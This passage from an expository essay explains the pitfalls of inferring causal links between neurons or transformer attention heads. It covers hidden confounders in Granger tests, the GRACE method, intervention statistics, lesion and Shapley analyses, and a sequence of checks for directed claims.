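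Adedayo tries instead to make the test strict enough for its results to be causal. He starts from Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is taken into account. In Adedayo's rule, the conditional test removes correlations due to a common cause, and the pairwise test guards against conditioning on a shared effect.

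A Granger test does not need that extra protection if the recording includes all of Y's causes. The test conditions only on the past, and once Y's causes are in the regression, nothing else in the past, including shared effects, can help predict Y. Adedayo's example conditions on an effect that comes after both of the variables he compares, which a Granger test would not do.

Conditioning on a third unit can create a false link when drivers are hidden. Suppose one hidden unit drives X and W, and another drives W and Y. X and Y are unrelated, but conditioning on W links them. Adedayo's extra pairwise test would reject this link, but he assumes in his argument that there are no hidden drivers. The test therefore helps mainly in cases that his argument excludes, and it also rejects real influences whose effects cancel out.

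### Why more data does not remove a hidden driver

A hidden driver biases estimates of influence, and a longer recording does not remove the bias. For example, two neurons might both respond to a stimulus and to a hidden signal, each with weight 1, without influencing each other. Suppose the stimulus and the hidden signal have variance 1, and each neuron has noise of variance 0.25. A regression of one neuron on the other and on the stimulus then gives the other neuron a weight of 0.8 and the stimulus a weight of 0.2, when the true weights are 0 and 1.

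In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) found that common methods, applied to recordings from the visual cortex, auditory cortex and hippocampus, typically overestimated how much neurons influence each other and underestimated the influence of the stimulus. Other researchers had found that a neuron's apparent response to a stimulus shrinks once a model includes its neighbours, and had concluded that the neighbours drive most of the neuron's activity. Simulations by Sachdeva and colleagues show that estimation errors alone can produce this shrinkage.

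Adding a term for the hidden signal did not solve the problem by itself, because it made the model non-identifiable, meaning that different combinations of weights fit the data equally well. The estimates were consistently wrong rather than scattered widely around the truth, so repeating the analysis would not expose the error.

Sachdeva and colleagues reduced the errors by working out which weights should be zero before estimating the rest. A network's architecture already determines some of those zeros. But a transformer's architecture allows nearly every link from an earlier layer to a later one, so a Granger model of attention heads is likely to attribute effects of the text to other heads.

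### What interventions add

Checking which links change between environments, such as different kinds of text, is not enough to identify the false ones. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* that a hidden driver that acts the same way everywhere creates a false link as stable as a real one. Their method, GRACE, looks for interventions that changed real connections in some of the environments, without requiring knowledge of where those interventions took place.

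GRACE splits each link's coefficient into a value shared by all environments and a deviation for each environment, with a penalty that keeps most deviations at zero. If a coefficient is 0.5 in seven environments and 0.1 in the other three, the penalty favours a shared value of 0.5 and three deviations of −0.4, which count as evidence that the link is real. If six of the ten environments had the lower value, the shared value would be 0.1 instead. The proof therefore requires an intervention on the link in at least one environment but fewer than half, with an effect large enough that the penalty doesn't set the deviation to zero.

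It also assumes that interventions change only real links and that the hidden driver's contribution to the coefficients stays the same. The second assumption is strong, because an intervention can alter how the recorded series vary together, which can also alter a false coefficient. In a language model, changing the kind of text would probably violate this assumption, since the text is itself the main hidden driver.

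A deliberate edit to the network is a better source of contrast. In the earlier example of two attention heads, a regression of B on A gives a coefficient of 1 if B reads A, and 0.8 if B bypasses A and reads the same token. These coefficients are hard to tell apart. If the researcher halves what A adds to the residual stream but records A before the halving, the first coefficient falls to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.8. Someone who made the edit could learn the same thing by comparing B's values with and without it, so GRACE would be more useful where nobody knows what changed. A set of fine-tuned versions of one model might be such a case, if each differed from the original in only a few connections.

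Researchers also need statistics to interpret interventions. Asiaee treats the result of a patching or ablation experiment as an estimate of an average score over stated sets of inputs and interventions. If the score lies between 0 and 1, estimating its average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes at most 738 randomly chosen tests, provided the researcher fixes the number in advance. The simplest method that lets the researcher check after every test and stop at any time gives a margin of 0.11 after 738 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, a method that adapts to how much the scores vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

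Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to compensate. The guarantee covers only the stated average, so a good score when swapping a tenth of a model's internal variables is little evidence of a good score when swapping half of them.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of the 6502 processor one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of their three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any one game.

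The intervention itself was sound, since Donkey Kong does fail to start without those transistors. The mistake is to infer a transistor's function from what breaks without it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. To establish a role, they recommend predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. For a language model, the equivalent is a set of prompts that differ in only one respect.

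Removing one unit at a time can also fail to show that a unit is relevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and six possible actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The connection probably keeps the neuron from disrupting the rest of the network, so losing the connection does harm only if the neuron is still there.

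They then removed many combinations of units and calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A unit's Shapley value is the average drop in score from removing it, across many different sets of units that are already missing. If either of two units is enough on its own to score 100 points, removing only one doesn't lower the score, but each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, and most of its contribution came through its connection to itself.

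Shapley values are only one way to divide credit, and they measure a unit's contribution in networks that are, on average, missing half their units. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated them by sampling 1,000 orders of removal, which would take about a million evaluations for a model with 1,024 heads. For a language model, removing small groups of units that appear redundant in the recordings is more practical.

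Joshi and colleagues point out a related limit of patching. If patching a set of components changes the output, that set is sufficient to change it, but another set might be too. It helps to patch in both directions, by restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean one.

### Checks for a directed claim

If a Granger test on recorded tokens finds a link from head A to head B, the first check is to compare the result with shuffled data. The researcher pairs A's trace from one prompt with B's trace from another, recalculates the Granger index, and repeats this many times. Each trace keeps its own trend and persistence, so the shuffled scores show how large the index can get without a shared text, and they also correct for its upward bias. But the real traces do share a text, so passing this check does not rule out a common driver.

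Reversing time catches a different error, a false link caused by unequal noise. In the first worked example, where X acts on Y one step later, running the recording backwards moves the whole index of 0.69 to the opposite direction. Suppose instead that X is a slowly drifting signal with variance 1, whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and Y is the same signal at the same moment plus noise of variance 1. With one lag, the index is 0.29 from X to Y and 0 from Y to X, only because X is less noisy. Reversing time changes neither number. If a link between two heads keeps its direction when the recording runs backwards, the likely cause is therefore a difference in noise. A false link from a common driver that reaches one head before the other would still pass this check, because it does change direction.

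The researcher should then repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, reading the same text. Joshi and colleagues warn that structure no more meaningful than a random baseline can score well on interpretability measures. If the untrained network has a similar link, the link is not evidence of anything the model learned. It might still be a real influence, because random weights also carry signals from one layer to the next.

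The next step is to condition on more variables, starting with the identity and position of the current and recent tokens, then the heads most strongly related to A and B. Conditioning on the full residual stream would remove every link, so the set of variables should stay well short of that. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other, so any links that remain between them show roughly how common false links still are. If the link from A to B disappears, either a common driver created it or another head carries the same information. It may be impossible to tell which from the recordings, so it is worth ablating A and the other head together before rejecting the link.

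Only an intervention on new prompts can confirm the link. Before running it, the researcher should write down how B ought to change when A does, and which other heads should stay the same. The patch should alter only what B receives from A. If B changes as predicted, the researcher can say that A influences B on prompts of that kind. The test should also include some links that the Granger analysis rejected, matched by layer. Without these, the researcher can't tell whether the analysis did better than choosing pairs at random. Butler and colleagues describe a score for whole graphs, structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of units for which the graph implies the wrong effect of an intervention.
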